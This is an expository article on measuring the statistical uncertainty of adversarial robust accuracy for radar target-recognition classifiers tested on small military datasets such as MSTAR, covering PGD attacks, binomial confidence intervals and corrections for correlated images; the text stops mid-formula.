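# Statistical uncertainty of robust accuracy measured on small military test sets

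## What a robust accuracy figure estimates, and how few images lie behind it

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a recognition model still classifies correctly while an attacker alters them within stated limits. Automatic target recognition (ATR) software assigns a class, such as a tank type, to an object in a sensor image. Engineers use robust accuracy to judge this software in settings where an opponent has every reason to fool it. The figure is an estimate from a sample, and in military work the sample is usually small because images of military vehicles are expensive to collect and their owners release few of them. A public test set may hold two or three hundred images of each vehicle type, often all of the same physical vehicle. Most authors publish the percentage with no margin of error.

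Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, provide a typical case. They trained a small neural network, Attn-CNN, to distinguish ten types of vehicle in radar images and to resist tampering with those images. On 2,425 test images, it reached 97.57% accuracy without an attack and 75.71% under attack. They mainly wanted to fit such networks onto low-power hardware of the kind a small satellite might carry, and they report no confidence interval, seeds or repeat runs. They give both figures to two decimals, but a single image moves either figure by 0.04 percentage points, and chance differences in which images ended up in the test set can move it considerably more.

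### How the attack produces the number

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms an image of the ground from the echoes it gathers along a flight path. It appeals to militaries because it works at night and through cloud. Researchers cut a small image, called a chip, around each vehicle and feed it to the classifier. Attn-CNN takes chips of 128 × 128 pixels, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1.

A threat model defines what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. Here the attacker may make each pixel brighter or darker by at most 8/255, about 3% of the full brightness scale, and knows everything about the network, including every parameter (a "white-box" attacker). Researchers write this limit as an L∞ bound of 8/255, meaning that it applies to the largest change to any one pixel.

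Within those limits Wickramasinghe and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack in this literature. It handles one chip at a time. The attacker computes how the model's loss, a number that grows as the model becomes more wrong, responds to each pixel. Every pixel then moves a small fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss, the attacker pulls any pixel that has strayed too far back to the limit, and the cycle repeats:

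x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + η · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x(t)), y)) ]

In this formula, x(t) is the chip after t steps, y its true class, f the model, L the loss, η the step size and Π the projection back to within the limit. Wickramasinghe and colleagues set η to 2/255, took 20 steps and started from the unaltered chip. A pixel that keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit after four steps, and the remaining 16 are used to find a more damaging combination of pixel changes. Other authors start PGD from a randomly disturbed copy of the chip, as *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* (2025) describes, so two papers can use the same name for slightly different attacks.

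Adversarial training places this attack inside the training loop. At each update the training program attacks the training chips, using the model as it stands, and then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss on the attacked versions. In symbols, training looks for

min over θ of the average, over training chips, of [ max over allowed x′ of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

The inner attack used to train Attn-CNN took 10 steps at the same limit of 8/255, so the test attack was a longer version of the one used in training.

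With these pieces in place, robust accuracy turns out to be a plain average. For test chip i, let zᵢ = 1 if the model gives the right class under every alteration the threat model allows, and zᵢ = 0 if even one alteration breaks it. Over n chips,

R̂ = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / n

For Attn-CNN, n is 2,425 and the sum is 1,836. Without an attack, the model classified 2,366 chips correctly and 59 incorrectly, so PGD caused 530 more errors. The hat on R̂ marks it as an estimate of R, the probability that z equals 1 for a chip drawn from some larger population, which the formula does not specify.

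Nobody can try every allowed alteration. PGD follows one path per chip, and a chip that is still classified correctly scores 1 even if another allowed alteration would have caused an error. A published robust accuracy is therefore accuracy under the attacks tried, which is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for the same chips.

A robust accuracy figure also means very little without its threat model. After adversarial training at a limit of 1/255, the five network designs in *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* kept roughly 70–90% accuracy on MSTAR chips under L∞ attacks of that size. At 3/255, their resistance to PGD almost completely failed. A figure of 85% from those experiments is therefore not comparable with Attn-CNN's 75.71% at 8/255, because the attack limits differ. The type of attack matters too. OTSA, used in *Semantic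 Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026), alters how parts of the scene scatter the radar beam, rather than altering pixels directly, and passes the result through a simulation of the sensor, so that the change corresponds to something an opponent could physically do. Robust accuracy against OTSA and robust accuracy against an L∞ bound are separate quantities, even for the same model and chips.

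### Ten vehicles in 2,425 chips

The chips come from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public US dataset from the 1990s that remains the usual benchmark. An airborne radar imaged parked vehicles from all compass directions at a resolution of about 30 centimetres. Each chip has an azimuth, the compass direction from which the radar imaged the vehicle, and a depression angle, the angle below horizontal at which the radar pointed. By convention, researchers train on the chips taken at 17° depression and test on those taken at 15°.

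*Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) tabulates the set by serial number, so vehicles can be counted as well as chips. In the ten-class test set used for Attn-CNN's figure, six classes have 273 or 274 chips each: the 2S1 howitzer, the BRDM2 scout car, the D7 bulldozer, the T62 tank, the ZIL131 truck and the ZSU23/4 anti-aircraft gun. The BMP2, BTR60 and BTR70 troop carriers and the T72 tank have 195 or 196 each. Eight of the ten classes are each represented by a single physical vehicle; all 274 chips of the 2S1, for example, show the same howitzer.

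The images were also taken from very similar angles. The nominal azimuth spacing is one degree, which would require 360 chips for a full circle. The actual counts give an average gap of about 1.3° for the larger classes and 1.8° for the smaller ones. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, point out that the training and test sets contain exactly the same vehicles, in the same configuration and at the same spots on the ground, at almost identical azimuths. For most test chips, then, the model has trained on a nearly identical image that differs by two degrees of depression and shares the same background, which can serve as a cue.

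Some papers test on 2,425 MSTAR chips and others on 3,203, because they include different numbers of vehicles from two classes. MSTAR has three individual BMP2s and three T72s, which differ in equipment such as side skirts. Using all six gives 3,203 test chips, including 587 of BMP2s and 582 of T72s, and 3,671 training chips. Using one of each gives 2,425 test chips and 2,747 training chips. Wickramasinghe and colleagues do not give serial numbers, but their training and test totals match only one choice, the BMP2 numbered 9563 and the T72 numbered 132. Their robust accuracy is therefore measured on ten vehicles, rather than the fourteen in the larger test set.

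Papers also differ in what they call "the MSTAR test set". *SRAW-Attack* (2026) splits the chips at random, three for training to one for testing, instead of by depression angle. A random split can put one chip in the training set and another from the same depression angle and a neighbouring azimuth in the test set, which makes the test chips even more like the training chips. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* tests its defence on 50 randomly chosen chips per class, 500 in all, so each chip changes its class's accuracy by 2 percentage points. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 versions of the standard three-class and ten-class tests and more than 33 of the tests under changed conditions.

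There are few alternatives to MSTAR. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* attributes this to the need to fly a radar, and expects new sets to appear only rarely. SAMPLE pairs measured chips with simulated ones, but the measured chips come from the MSTAR flights, with one serial number per vehicle. Doing well on both MSTAR and SAMPLE therefore does not show that a model works on data from two separate campaigns.

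| Set | Vehicle types | Images in the set | Images in the usual test part | Test images per type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, ten classes | 10 military | 14,557 | 2,425 or 3,203 | 195–274, or up to 587 |
| SAMPLE, measured part | 10 military | 1,345 | 539 | about 54 |
| QinetiQ | 9 | 4,006 | – | – |
| ATRNet-STAR | 40 civilian | 194,324 | 29,284 | about 730 |

The SAMPLE test chips cover only azimuths from 10° to 80°, as Camus and colleagues note, so they leave out views from straight ahead, from the side and from behind. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) give the sizes of the 2004 QinetiQ set and of ATRNet-STAR in *ATRNet-STAR*. They built ATRNet-STAR over nearly two years to replace MSTAR, but it holds civilian vehicles, so it cannot substitute for a military test set. Its 194,324 images include every view in two coordinate systems and four polarisations (orientations of the radar wave),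 so only an eighth of them, roughly 24,000, are separate views of its 40 vehicle types. This is still a large set for the field, though its main test part comes from a random 7:3 split.

### Writing down the claim

The margin of error for 1,836 successes out of 2,425 depends on what the figure is claimed to estimate, and the count supports a narrow claim far better than a broad one. *MSTAR evaluation methodology* (Ross and Mossing, 1999) lists the selection of test conditions, the fine points of defining a figure of merit, and the independence of the evaluators among the lessons from three years of the original MSTAR evaluations. The public benchmark no longer has that independence, because every developer now has the test chips before starting.

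In the narrowest reading, 75.71% applies only to these ten vehicles, imaged by this radar at 15° depression, on the ground where they stood during the collection. Liu and colleagues observe that most public MSTAR images come from one location. A claim about "T72s" would also cover tanks with different equipment, wear and turret positions, parked elsewhere, but the T72 images among the 2,425 chips all show the same tank.

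The sentence also has to specify the threat model, because "robust to adversarial attack" alone is too vague to be true or false. It should give the type and size of the perturbation limit, what the attacker knows, which attack the testers ran, and for how many steps.

Dividing successes by chips weights each class by its share of the chips, and those shares reflect how the flights went, not how often a soldier will meet each vehicle. In the 2,425-chip set, the D7 bulldozer counts for 40% more than the T72. The weights also differ between versions of the test set. Suppose a model had 60% robust accuracy on BMP2s and T72s and 80% on everything else. These two classes make up 16% of the smaller test set and 36% of the larger one, so the model would score 76.8% on one and 72.7% on the other, even though its accuracy on each class is the same. An author can avoid this problem by averaging the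 ten class accuracies with equal weight, or by weighting them to match an expected mission. If the user mainly cares about the T72, the relevant figure is the accuracy on that class, which is measured on 196 chips.

Last, the claim may be about a particular trained model or about the method that produced it. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the chips, so running the same method again gives a different model. Kreucher (2023), in *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks*, therefore trained every network 100 times on SAMPLE and reported the mean and standard deviation of its accuracy; Camus and colleagues averaged over 50 trainings. A researcher who claims that one training method beats another needs these repeated runs, but an acquisition office that will field one fixed set of parameters does not.

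The data for Attn-CNN support roughly this claim: under a 20-step white-box PGD attack with an L∞ limit of 8/255, this trained model correctly classifies about 76% of MSTAR radar chips of these ten individual vehicles at 15° depression. Reporting only "75.71% robust" leaves out these conditions.

### Five sources of error

Even a well-worded claim can miss the true value, for reasons that behave differently and need different remedies.

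- Another 2,425 chips from the same population would, by chance alone, give a somewhat different share of successes.
- Neighbouring views of one vehicle tend to succeed or fail together, so correlated chips carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones.
- A collection campaign, meaning one measurement exercise with a given sensor, site, season and set of vehicles, holds fixed many things that will vary in use, and more chips from the same campaign do not change that.
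- The attack may fail to find an alteration that would have fooled the model, and every such failure pushes the figure up.
- A new training run with another seed, the number that fixes the random choices, would produce a model with its own robust accuracy.

### What a confidence interval promises

A confidence interval is a range that an analyst computes from the test results, and the "95%" describes the method of computing it. Suppose the true robust accuracy is 75%, and a hundred teams each draw a fresh sample of chips, run the same attack on the same model and compute a range by the same method. Their ranges will differ because their samples do. If the method works as stated, about 95 of the hundred ranges will contain 75%.

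In practice a team has only one range and cannot tell whether it is one of the unlucky ones that miss the true value. The 95% describes how often the method produces ranges that contain the true value over many repetitions. Because the true value is fixed, a range of, say, 73% to 78% does not strictly have a 95% chance of containing it. Reading the range that way seldom does much harm if the reader only wants to know how seriously to take the second digit, but forgetting what stays the same across the repetitions does more.

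A method's coverage is how often its range captures the true value. The stated 95% is calculated from assumptions, usually that the chips are independent of one another. If those assumptions fail, the actual coverage can be much lower, with no sign of it in the printed range. Coverage also depends on what changes between the imagined repetitions. In the textbook version, each team draws new chips but keeps the same ten vehicles, field, PGD settings and trained parameters. The width of the range then reflects only the chance selection of chips, not the variation from using a different T72, a stronger attack or a second training run. To account for those as well, an analyst has to imagine repetitions in which the vehicles, attack and training run also change, and needs data in which they did.

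## Computing an interval when the images are independent

The simplest case is one in which testers draw every chip at random, independently of the others, and keep the model, the vehicles and the attack fixed. Each chip then behaves like one toss of a weighted coin: with probability R the model classifies it correctly under attack. The number of successes S among n chips follows the binomial distribution,

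P(S = k) = C(n, k) · R^k · (1 − R)^(n−k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n chips succeed. Some chips can be harder than others without spoiling this, because random drawing averages over the difficulty. The estimate R̂ = S/n varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation, called its standard error, of

SE = √( R(1 − R) / n )

The standard error is largest when R is 50% and shrinks as R nears 0% or 100%. It is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many chips.

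MSTAR chips are not independent, so the intervals below are too narrow for them. Ross (2003), in *Accurate confidence intervals for binomial proportion and Poisson rate estimation*, a US Air Force Research Laboratory paper, limits this kind of calculation to a random sample from a representative population, well separated from the training data. He says testers rarely meet even one of those conditions, but he still considers the calculation worth getting right as a foundation for more general ones. The corrections for correlated chips start from it.

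These intervals are well established. The US standards institute NIST sets them out for probabilities of detection and identification in its Technical Note 2119. Authors still often leave them out. Kerekes (2008) complained that papers on target detection present rates from very few samples as precise values, with no error bars.

### Four formulas

Below, α is the error rate the analyst accepts, and z is the matching point on the standard normal curve. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05 and z is 1.96.

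The normal interval, also called the Wald interval, is the one in most textbooks:

R̂ ± z · √( R̂(1 − R̂) / n )

The Wald interval approximates the binomial distribution with a normal curve and uses the estimate R̂ in place of the unknown R in the standard error. It is easy to compute and works well with thousands of image chips and a middling accuracy. But if R̂ is too high, say 95% when the true accuracy is 88%, the standard error is too small, so larger overestimates give narrower intervals.

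Wilson's interval avoids this by asking, for each candidate value of R, whether R̂ lies within z standard errors of it, with the standard error computed at that candidate. The limits are the two values of R that solve

(R̂ − R)² = z² · R(1 − R) / n

This is a quadratic equation in R, and its solutions are

(S + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± [ z√n / (n + z²) ] · √( R̂(1 − R̂) + z²/(4n) )

The Wilson interval is centred slightly nearer 50% than R̂ is, as if the tester had added about two successes and two failures to the count. It never extends below 0% or above 100%. A simplified version, the Agresti–Coull interval, adds exactly two of each and then applies the normal formula. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend Agresti–Coull for more than 40 samples because it is easy to remember, and Wilson or Jeffreys for 40 or fewer.

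Clopper and Pearson used the binomial distribution itself and no normal curve. Their lower limit is the value of R at which S or more successes would occur with probability α/2, and their upper limit is the value at which S or fewer would. Software finds both as quantiles of the beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1:

lower = B(α/2; S, n − S + 1), upper = B(1 − α/2; S + 1, n − S)

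Here B(q; a, b) is the point below which a share q of the Beta(a, b) distribution lies. This "exact" interval is guaranteed to contain the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever the true value is, but the guarantee makes it wider. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) gives formulas for the extra width and for the increase in sample size needed to offset it.

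The Jeffreys interval comes from Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst starts with a spread of plausible values for R and updates it with the data. The starting spread here is Beta(½, ½), which carries very little information, and the limits are

lower = B(α/2; S + ½, n − S + ½), upper = B(1 − α/2; S + ½, n − S + ½)

The Bayesian interval's limits are usually close to Wilson's. Readers who accept its prior distribution can say that the true robust accuracy, R, lies in the interval with 95% probability. Most readers want to make this statement, and the other three intervals don't support it. Over repeated tests, the Bayesian interval also contains R about 95% of the time, except when R is very close to 0% or 100%.

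### Three cases worked by hand

For Attn-CNN, the network that Wickramasinghe and colleagues attacked on MSTAR, S is 1,836 and n is 2,425. R̂(1 − R̂) is 0.757 × 0.243 = 0.184. Dividing by 2,425 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0087, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.017. The published 75.71% therefore has an interval of ±1.7 points, or 74.0% to 77.4%, and all four formulas agree on those limits to one decimal. The interval is wide enough that even the first decimal of the published figure carries very little information about the population. The clean accuracy on the same test set, 2,366 of 2,425, has a much tighter Wilson interval of 96.9% to 98.1%, because R(1 − R) is small near 100%.

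Suppose a tester has only 30 chips and the model survives the attack on 24 of them. The normal formula gives a standard error of √(0.16/30) = 0.073 and a range of 65.7% to 94.3%. Wilson's interval has a centre of (24 + 1.92)/(30 + 3.84) = 0.766 and a half-width of 0.317 × √(0.16 + 0.032) = 0.139, so its range is 62.7% to 90.5%. It reaches 17 points below the observed 80% but only about 10 above, because the standard error depends on R. The standard error would be 8.8 points if R were 62.7% but only 5.4 if R were 90.5%, so chance is less likely to pull a result far below a high true value.

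If the model is correct under attack on all 30 chips, the normal interval fails because R̂(1 − R̂) is zero, which makes the standard error zero and reduces the interval to the single point 100%. The bootstrap, which resamples the chips, fails in the same way because every resample also contains 30 successes. Yet a model with a true robust accuracy of 95% would be correct on all 30 chips about one time in five (0.95³⁰ = 0.21).

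A tester in this position usually wants to know only how bad the model could be, and a one-sided bound answers that. The probability of 30 successes out of 30 is R³⁰. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

R = 0.05^(1/30) = 0.905

so the one-sided 95% lower bound is about 90.5%. Any lower value of R would have produced a perfect score less than one time in twenty. (Planners of zero-failure tests run the same calculation backwards.) A two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% for the lower side, so its lower limit is a little lower, at 88.4% by Clopper–Pearson.

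| 95% interval, two-sided | 1,836 of 2,425 | 24 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (Wald) | 74.0–77.4% | 65.7–94.3% | 100–100% |
| Wilson | 74.0–77.4% | 62.7–90.5% | 88.6–100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 74.0–77.4% | 61.4–92.3% | 88.4–100% |
| Jeffreys | 74.0–77.4% | 63.3–91.2% | 92.0–100% |

The lower Jeffreys limit for a perfect score is too optimistic. Brown and colleagues traced a sharp drop in coverage near 100% to this limit, and their modified version replaces it with the Clopper–Pearson value, 0.025^(1/n). For 24 correct out of 30, the Clopper–Pearson interval is about 11% wider than Wilson's. With 2,425 chips the difference is about 1%, so a tester with that many can get Clopper–Pearson's guaranteed coverage with little extra width.

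### How often the intervals contain the true value

Statisticians can compute the coverage of any of these intervals exactly by adding the binomial probabilities of all the counts whose interval contains the true value. Brown and colleagues did this for the normal interval and found that its coverage is erratic. With 100 samples, a nominal 95% interval covers a true proportion of 0.106 in 95.2% of tests but a true proportion of 0.107 in only 91.1%. Swapping successes and failures doesn't change the coverage, so the same figures apply to robust accuracies of 89.4% and 89.3%.

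The jump occurs because the number of correct answers must be a whole number. If the model gets 94 of 100 chips right, the normal interval has a lower limit of 89.35%. About 4% of tests produce exactly 94 correct answers, and the intervals from all of them stop containing the true accuracy when it falls from 89.4% to 89.3%.

More data do not reliably fix this. At a true accuracy of 80%, coverage is 94.6% with 30 samples but 92.8% with 98. At 99.5%, it rises to 94.5% with 591 samples, then falls to 79.2% with 592. Textbooks commonly allow the normal interval once n·R and n·(1 − R) both reach 5 or 10, but coverage is only 91.9% with 40 samples at a true accuracy of 50%, which easily meets that condition. The normal interval for 24 of 30 may therefore be quite sound if the true accuracy is near 80%, but the tester cannot tell from the data whether it is.

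In *Confidence intervals for ATR performance metrics*, Ross (2001) wrote programs to compute intervals for the small samples and near-perfect scores typical of ATR testing. He found that the actual error rates of the usual methods could differ from their stated rates by up to 50%, so a 95% interval might miss the true value 7.5% or 2.5% of the time instead of 5%. He estimated that this was equivalent to an error of 10–15% in the width of the interval, or 10–15% more samples for the same confidence.

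His 2003 paper shows that the Clopper–Pearson interval's actual error rate never exceeds the nominal rate, but is often lower by a fifth or more. In some small samples it is over 60% lower, so that a nominal 5% becomes less than 2%. The normal interval's error rate exceeds the nominal rate when scores are very high or very low. Ross recommends the normal interval at the 95% level only for more than 600 samples and proportions between 0.2 and 0.8. Attn-CNN's robust accuracy meets both conditions, but its clean accuracy falls outside that range. No single class in either version of the MSTAR test set reaches 600 chips.

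He proposed instead the shortest interval containing 95% of the posterior probability, starting from a uniform prior. For 90 successes in 100, this gives 83.1% to 94.85%. To check the method, he drew a true proportion at random between 0 and 1, simulated a test and computed the interval. He did this 567,900 times, and 28,142 of the intervals (4.96%) missed the true proportion. That is close to the intended 5%, but it is an average over all true proportions, so the method could still miss too often at a particular model's accuracy.

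*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tests several intervals on small simulated datasets. It concerns language models, but each question is scored as right or wrong, so the same binomial mathematics applies to images. The simulation drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). At 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson's interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior stayed close to the stated level even in the smaller datasets, while the bootstrap did poorly.

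Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated 2,000 tests for each combination of pass rate and sample size, using twelve fixed pass rates from 2% to 98%. The table gives the average coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

| Images or questions | 15 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (Wald) | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 96.0% | 94.6% |
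| Jeffreys | 96.3% | 95.0% | 94.7% | 95.4% | 95.1% |

The normal interval looks worse here than in the simulation by Bowyer and colleagues largely because seven of the twelve pass rates used here are at or below 10% or at or above 90%, where the formula is weakest. When Arawjo drew small subsets from real benchmark results and treated the full benchmark score as the true value, the normal interval contained that value 84.9% of the time with 15 questions and 94.9% with 100. The Wilson interval contained it about 96% of the time throughout.

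Even the better methods have lower coverage in some settings than their averages suggest. In the least favourable simulated setting, coverage fell to 90.8% for Wilson's method and 89.0% for Jeffreys, while Clopper–Pearson never went below 95.0%. Clopper–Pearson intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson's on average. Wilson's method is the sensible default for a research paper. Clopper–Pearson suits a claim that someone will hold the tester to, such as a contractual minimum, because guaranteed coverage at every true value then justifies the extra width. Printing the count (1,836 of 2,425) next to the percentage lets readers compute the other intervals.

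### From the average to single classes

The interval of ±1.7 points applies to the average over ten vehicle types. The smallest classes have 195 chips each, and at 75.7% accuracy the standard error is √(0.184/195) = 0.031, which gives a 95% interval of about ±6 points. For a class with 274 chips, the interval is about ±5 points. In the semantic-smoothing experiments, which used 50 chips per class, the same accuracy would have an interval of about ±12 points.

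These widths apply to one class that the reader picked before seeing the results. A reader who wants 95% confidence that all ten classes' intervals contain their true values needs wider ones. If the classes are independent, the chance that ten ordinary 95% intervals all contain their true values is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

The usual remedy, Bonferroni's correction, divides the permitted 5% error by the number of classes. With ten classes, each gets a 99.5% interval, z rises from 1.96 to 2.81, and the interval at 195 chips grows from ±6 to ±8.6 points. The chance that at least one interval misses its true value is then at most 10 × 0.5% = 5%, even if the classes' results are related. Šidák's correction assumes independence and allows each class a slightly larger error, 1 − 0.95^(1/10) = 0.51%. Arawjo prefers it for comparing many models at once, but for ten classes it narrows the interval by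 only about 0.02 points.

With 30 chips per class, simultaneous intervals are too wide to be very informative. For a class with 24 successes out of 30, the simultaneous Wilson interval runs from 54% to 93%, which is consistent with both a nearly useless model and an excellent one.

An author who averages the ten class accuracies with equal weight needs a slightly different standard error. If R̂_c is the accuracy on class c and n_c its number of chips, then

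SE = (1/10) · √( sum over the ten classes of R̂_c(1 − R̂_c) / n_c )

With the MSTAR counts and every class at 75.7%, this again gives ±1.7 points. If accuracy differs between classes, the interval is slightly narrower, because the test fixes the number of chips in each class and so the mix of classes can't vary. With five classes at 60%, five at 90% and equal numbers of chips, it would be about 6% narrower than the interval from the simple binomial formula. The simple formula is still safe to use, since it makes the interval slightly too wide rather than too narrow.

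### Why the worst class looks bad

Authors and reviewers naturally look at the lowest number in a per-class table, and an opponent would too. That number is biased. Suppose a model has a true robust accuracy of exactly 75% on all ten classes. The ten measured accuracies will scatter around 75%, and the lowest of them will be low because it is the lowest. For ten independent draws from a normal curve, the smallest lies on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so

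expected lowest class ≈ R − 1.54 · √( R(1 − R) / n_c )

With 195 chips per class, one standard deviation is 3.1 points and the lowest of the ten class accuracies is expected to be about 70%. With 30 chips per class, one standard deviation is 7.9 points and the expected minimum is between 62% and 63%, so a paper could report a twelve-point weakness on one vehicle when no such weakness exists. Even with 195 chips per class, the chance that at least one class scores below 70% is more than 40%.

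A low score on the worst class is evidence of a real weakness only if it is lower than chance would plausibly produce among ten equally accurate classes. If every class had a true accuracy of 75%, the lowest score would have to fall to about 66% with 195 chips per class, or to 50% with 30, before a minimum that low had less than a 5% probability of occurring by chance. The classes in the MSTAR test set differ in size, and scores vary most for the four smallest (the three troop carriers and the T72 tank). If all ten vehicles were equally hard to protect, one of those four would still have the lowest score more than 40% of the time.

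The bias can also make an ineffective change look like an improvement. Suppose a developer picks out the worst class, changes the training to help it and tests again on fresh chips. If the true accuracy was 75% before the change, the score will rise from 70% to 75% on average even if the change did nothing. For a fair comparison, the developer can also run the unchanged model on the same fresh chips.

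## Correcting for images that repeat one another

The intervals so far treat each chip as an independent draw, but two chips of one howitzer taken a degree apart are nearly duplicates. They show the same metal surfaces at almost the same angle on the same patch of ground, and the network extracts nearly the same features from both. If a small change pushes one chip into the wrong class, a similar change will probably do the same to the other. PGD computes its steps from nearly the same image in both cases, so it tends to succeed on both chips or fail on both.

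Attacks on camera systems can depend on viewing direction too. At the Dutch research organisation TNO, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) studied an attack that stops a detector from finding vehicles in video taken from 1 to 5 kilometres away. They assume that such attacks can be sensitive to an object's type, orientation, position and scale. Where orientation matters, successes and failures come in runs as the sensor moves around the vehicle. The length of those runs for radar chips is an open question, because a radar echo can change sharply within a few degrees as a flat surface moves into or out of line with the beam.

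### The design effect

A cluster is a group of images whose outcomes tend to agree, and the intraclass correlation ρ measures how strongly they agree, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Suppose a model has 80% robust accuracy and fails on one image. If outcomes are independent, it fails on another image from the same cluster with probability 20%. That probability rises to 36% at ρ = 0.2 and to 60% at ρ = 0.5.

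The effect on the margin of error follows from the rule for the variance of a sum, which adds up every single variance and the covariance of every ordered pair. Each outcome z has variance σ² = R(1 − R). A cluster of m chips contributes m variances and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance ρσ², so

Var(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m) = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With K independent clusters there are n = Km chips. Adding K such variances and dividing by n² gives the variance of the estimate:

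Var(R̂) = [ R(1 − R) / n ] · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first bracket is the ordinary binomial variance, and the second is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies that variance. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent images that would give the same precision. It equals n when ρ is 0 and K, the number of clusters, when ρ is 1. For a fixed number of clusters, the effective sample size cannot exceed K/ρ, however closely the radar samples each one. When clusters differ in size, the sum of their squared sizes divided by n replaces m.

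### Six or seven arcs

The QinetiQ set of nine vehicle types shows how much this can matter. Its test part has about 110 chips per class, spaced roughly 1° apart on separate arcs of the flight circle. At about 16 chips per arc, that makes six or seven arcs, which together cover less than a third of the directions from which a radar could see the vehicle. The table applies Wilson's formula to a class with 80% measured robust accuracy, using the effective sample size instead of the chip count.

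| ρ (illustrative) | Design effect | Effective images out of 110 | 95% interval around 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 110 | 72–86% |
| 0.05 | 1.75 | 63 | 69–88% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 28 | 62–91% |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 13 | 53–93% |
| 1 | 16 | 7 | 43–96% |

The values of ρ are illustrative. Nobody appears to have published a measured intraclass correlation for ATR outcomes, with or without an attack, so readers can't tell which row applies to a published result. If ρ is 0.2 and the tester uses the ordinary normal formula, the nominal 95% interval is half as wide as it should be and contains the true value only about 67% of the time. At ρ = 0.5, coverage falls to about 50%.

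The formula gives every pair of chips in an arc the same correlation, although chips 1° apart are surely more correlated than chips 15° apart. It is still exact if ρ is the average correlation over all pairs in the arc, but a tester who uses the correlation between adjacent chips instead will overcorrect. Suppose the correlation is r between neighbours, r² at two steps, r³ at three, and so on. If r is 0.5, the average over an arc of 16 chips is only 0.12, and the class has 40 effective images, whereas using 0.5 as ρ would give 13. For the average to reach 0.2, r would have to be about 0.65, and for it to reach 0.5, about 0.87.

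### Choosing the cluster

In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) describe a general method for accuracy figures from clustered data, intended mainly for medical tests. They advise defining clusters at the highest level at which the groups are independent. If a study has several measurements per visit and several visits per patient, the patient is the cluster. The method allows any pattern of correlation within a cluster, so the tester doesn't have to model how correlation falls with angle.

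In automatic target recognition (ATR), the right level at which to cluster images depends on the claim. If the claim is about T72s in general, each individual tank is a cluster. A class with only one tank then has only one cluster, and no formula can estimate a variance from that. If the claim is only about the particular tank in the test set, each arc of viewing angles is a cluster.

MSTAR has no gaps between arcs, so a tester has to cut the circle into sectors. Chips on either side of a cut still resemble each other, so the sectors must be much wider than the runs of successes and failures. A tester can check this by repeating the calculation with sectors of 20°, 30° and 45°. If the standard error keeps growing with the width, the narrower sectors are not independent.

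Dividing the views of each vehicle into 30° sectors gives 120 clusters of about 20 chips for the ten vehicles used to measure Attn-CNN's 75.7%. If the correlation within a cluster, ρ, is 0.2, the 2,425 chips are equivalent to about 500 independent ones, and the interval widens from ±1.7 points to ±3.8. At ρ = 0.5, it is ±5.6.

The correction is unnecessary if the MSTAR figure describes only the average over all azimuths for these ten vehicles as they stood during that collection. MSTAR samples the circle so evenly that hardly any directions are missing, and even the uncorrected interval is probably too wide. The correction becomes necessary if the claim extends to another pass on another day, when the outcomes of a whole sector could change together. For the QinetiQ chips, even a claim limited to their own collection needs the correction if it covers all directions, because most of the circle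 lies outside the arcs.

### From outcomes to a standard error

The rest of the calculation needs a file with one row per chip, giving its cluster and whether the model classified it correctly under attack. An overall percentage and a chip count are not enough. Let cluster i have mᵢ chips, Sᵢ successes and success rate p̂ᵢ. To estimate ρ, the tester compares the variation between clusters, B, with the variation inside them, W. For clusters of equal size m,

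B = m · sum of (p̂ᵢ − R̂)² / (K − 1)

W = m · sum of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) / (n − K)

ρ̂ = (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W)

In an invented example, a class has seven arcs of 16 chips, and under attack the model correctly classifies 16, 16, 15, 14, 13, 10 and 6 of them. That is 90 correct out of 112, or 80.4%. B is 0.84 and W is 0.12, so ρ̂ is 0.27 and the design effect is 5.1. The 112 chips therefore carry as much information as 22 independent ones.

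The cluster-robust variance skips ρ and works from the cluster totals. Hong and colleagues derive it for any metric that is a smooth function of the table of true against predicted classes, including the F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms. For plain accuracy it reduces to

SE² = (1/n²) · sum over clusters of (Sᵢ − mᵢR̂)²

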